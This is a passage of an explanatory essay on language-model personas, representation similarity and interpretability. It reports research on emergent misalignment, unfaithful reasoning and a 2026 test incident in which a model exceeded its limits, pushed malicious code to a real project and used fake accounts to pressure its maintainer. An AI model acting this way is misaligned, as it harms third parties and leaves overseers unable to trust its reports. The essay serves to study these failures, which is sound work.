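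A language model may not have settled on a character in advance, as an actor would. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a chatbot agrees to think of an object, and says that it is smaller than a car, not alive and found in a kitchen. The player gives up, and the chatbot says it was a spoon. If the player has the software generate that last answer again, it may say "kettle," which fits the earlier answers just as well. Each answer had narrowed the set of objects that would fit, but the chatbot had never chosen one. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is likewise a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

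A model can avoid this in the game by first writing the object down where the player can't see it. Many models now write out private reasoning before they answer, so they could easily record the object there.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a character can have beliefs and goals, as Hamlet does, but that the model producing it has none. A chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as champions. On their account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, whereas a person who gave that answer would believe something false. They write that "it is role-play all the way down," with no real self behind the characters and no scheming creature using them for its own ends.

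Treating a chatbot's behavior as role-play therefore lets people say that it "wants" or "knows" things, as long as they remember that these words describe a character. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan recalls that this framing permits such language "with a degree of impunity." But a chatbot that can send email may do as much harm while playing a blackmailer as a real blackmailer would. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between role-play and the real thing looks "a little moot" in such cases.

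Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, observes that disembodied, mind-like things are no longer confined to science fiction, folklore and theology, and asks whether any idea of consciousness could fit such exotic things. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further, arguing that the character a language model plays really has a mind, although the underlying model does not. It reasons that people cannot efficiently predict a conversation without attributing beliefs and wishes to the character. If so, the case for the character having a mind is only as strong as those predictions, which become less reliable when the character does more than talk.

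### Villains from the training text

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have developed a similar account with more evidence. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant in human terms and adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions that Claude once promised to deliver snacks to the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Nobody would have trained Claude to say that, but a model simulating a human character might say it.

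An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 fits this account well. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for computer code with code that contains security holes, without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code. In some, it said that AIs should enslave humans. In a second version of the training examples, the user asked for insecure code for a class on security. The assistant's code was the same, but the malice almost entirely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned from the first set of examples that it was playing someone who secretly harms people.

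We can follow the reasoning from bad code to bad character, but the result is still strange because the model recommended enslaving humanity, which few programmers who cut corners go on to do. It behaved more like a villain in a bad film than a dishonest programmer, and its training text contains many such villains.

Researchers can also find some of these traits inside a model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of internal activity that control a model's character traits. To find the pattern for flattery, for example, the researchers compare the model's activity when it flatters the user with its activity when it doesn't. Adding the difference to the model's activity makes it flatter people more.

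The evidence about characters does not by itself rule out the shoggoth. *The persona selection model* places the shoggoth at one end of a range of views, as an "outer agent" that could control the Assistant like a puppet for its own purposes. A skilled enough agent would produce the same blazer and the same villain.

### Do different networks find the same ideas?

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learns from text and another from pictures. This resembles Minsky's argument that different minds will find the same simple ideas.

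"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) compared language models with vision models using about a thousand captioned pictures. For each captioned picture, a language model picked out the ten others with the most similar captions, and a vision model picked out the ten with the most similar images. Two unrelated networks would have an average of about 0.1 items in common on their lists of ten. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, and the best pairing had an average of about 1.6 items in common. That is roughly sixteen times what chance would produce, but more than eight of the ten items still didn't match.

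Language models resemble one another much more closely. In 2025, Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. They built a translator that converts one model's embeddings into another's, and trained it without using the same text in both forms. For some pairs of models, it matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without a mistake.

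In 2026, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the similarity in how networks arrange ideas overall disappeared, though networks still tended to place the same things close together.

These networks learned from much the same internet data, so their similarities may come from what people write and photograph rather than from ideas any mind would arrive at. Two networks could also resemble each other and both be unlike us.

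### How a model adds 36 and 59

When a model explains how it reached an answer, the explanation can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the total at around 92. Another gives the last digit, 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

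The model had learned one way to add and, from people's explanations, a different way to explain addition. People do something similar, though the mismatch seems quite alien. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was by far the most popular, but the shoppers talked about the quality of the fabric, and none of them mentioned position.

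A model's written reasoning can also leave out the real reason for its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent.

### Harmful when asked

An incident in July 2026 was more serious than a mistaken account of addition. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts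 to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas," as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it was mistaken about the facts. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the situation.

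After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. It still attacked in every run, even with all sixteen additions. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the investigators asked just whether the maintainer was real.

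The model's reasoning was also poor. It often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the investigators found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning," psychologists' term for reasoning toward the conclusion one prefers.

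The failure has a familiar name, and people also do things they would condemn if asked. But the answers and the attacks came from separate runs of the model, not from one person who wavered. On Shanahan's account, the model may have played a careful adviser when questioned and a hacker determined to win when given the half-finished task. The investigators suggest, more cautiously, that training in good behavior may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. In either case, asking the model what it thinks of an attack is a poor way to learn whether it will carry one out.

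In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent, and six other models in 8 percent or fewer. Newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so the investigators couldn't tell whether the models had improved or recognized the test.

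Järviniemi and colleagues still relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, and say they could not have understood the incident without it.

### Reading the machine instead

A language model should be easier to study than the alien ocean in Lem's *Solaris*. Lem's solarists could rarely get the ocean to do the same thing twice, but researchers can restart a model from the same point as often as they like, change one fact each time, and record all of its internal activity.

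Even so, a complete explanation has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team originally wanted to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety within about eighteen months. A team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

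Researchers are having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. One tool for this, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in activity partway through a model would affect the words it produces later, and uses this to list the concepts the model is working with. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. In Haiku's addition, a tool like this might pick up the estimate near 92 that the model never mentioned.

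The need for such tools is growing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn activity into text, but its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding a model's parts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that individual neurons, long considered too muddled to study directly, are mostly quiet, predictable and easy to describe in a few words. One example is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.
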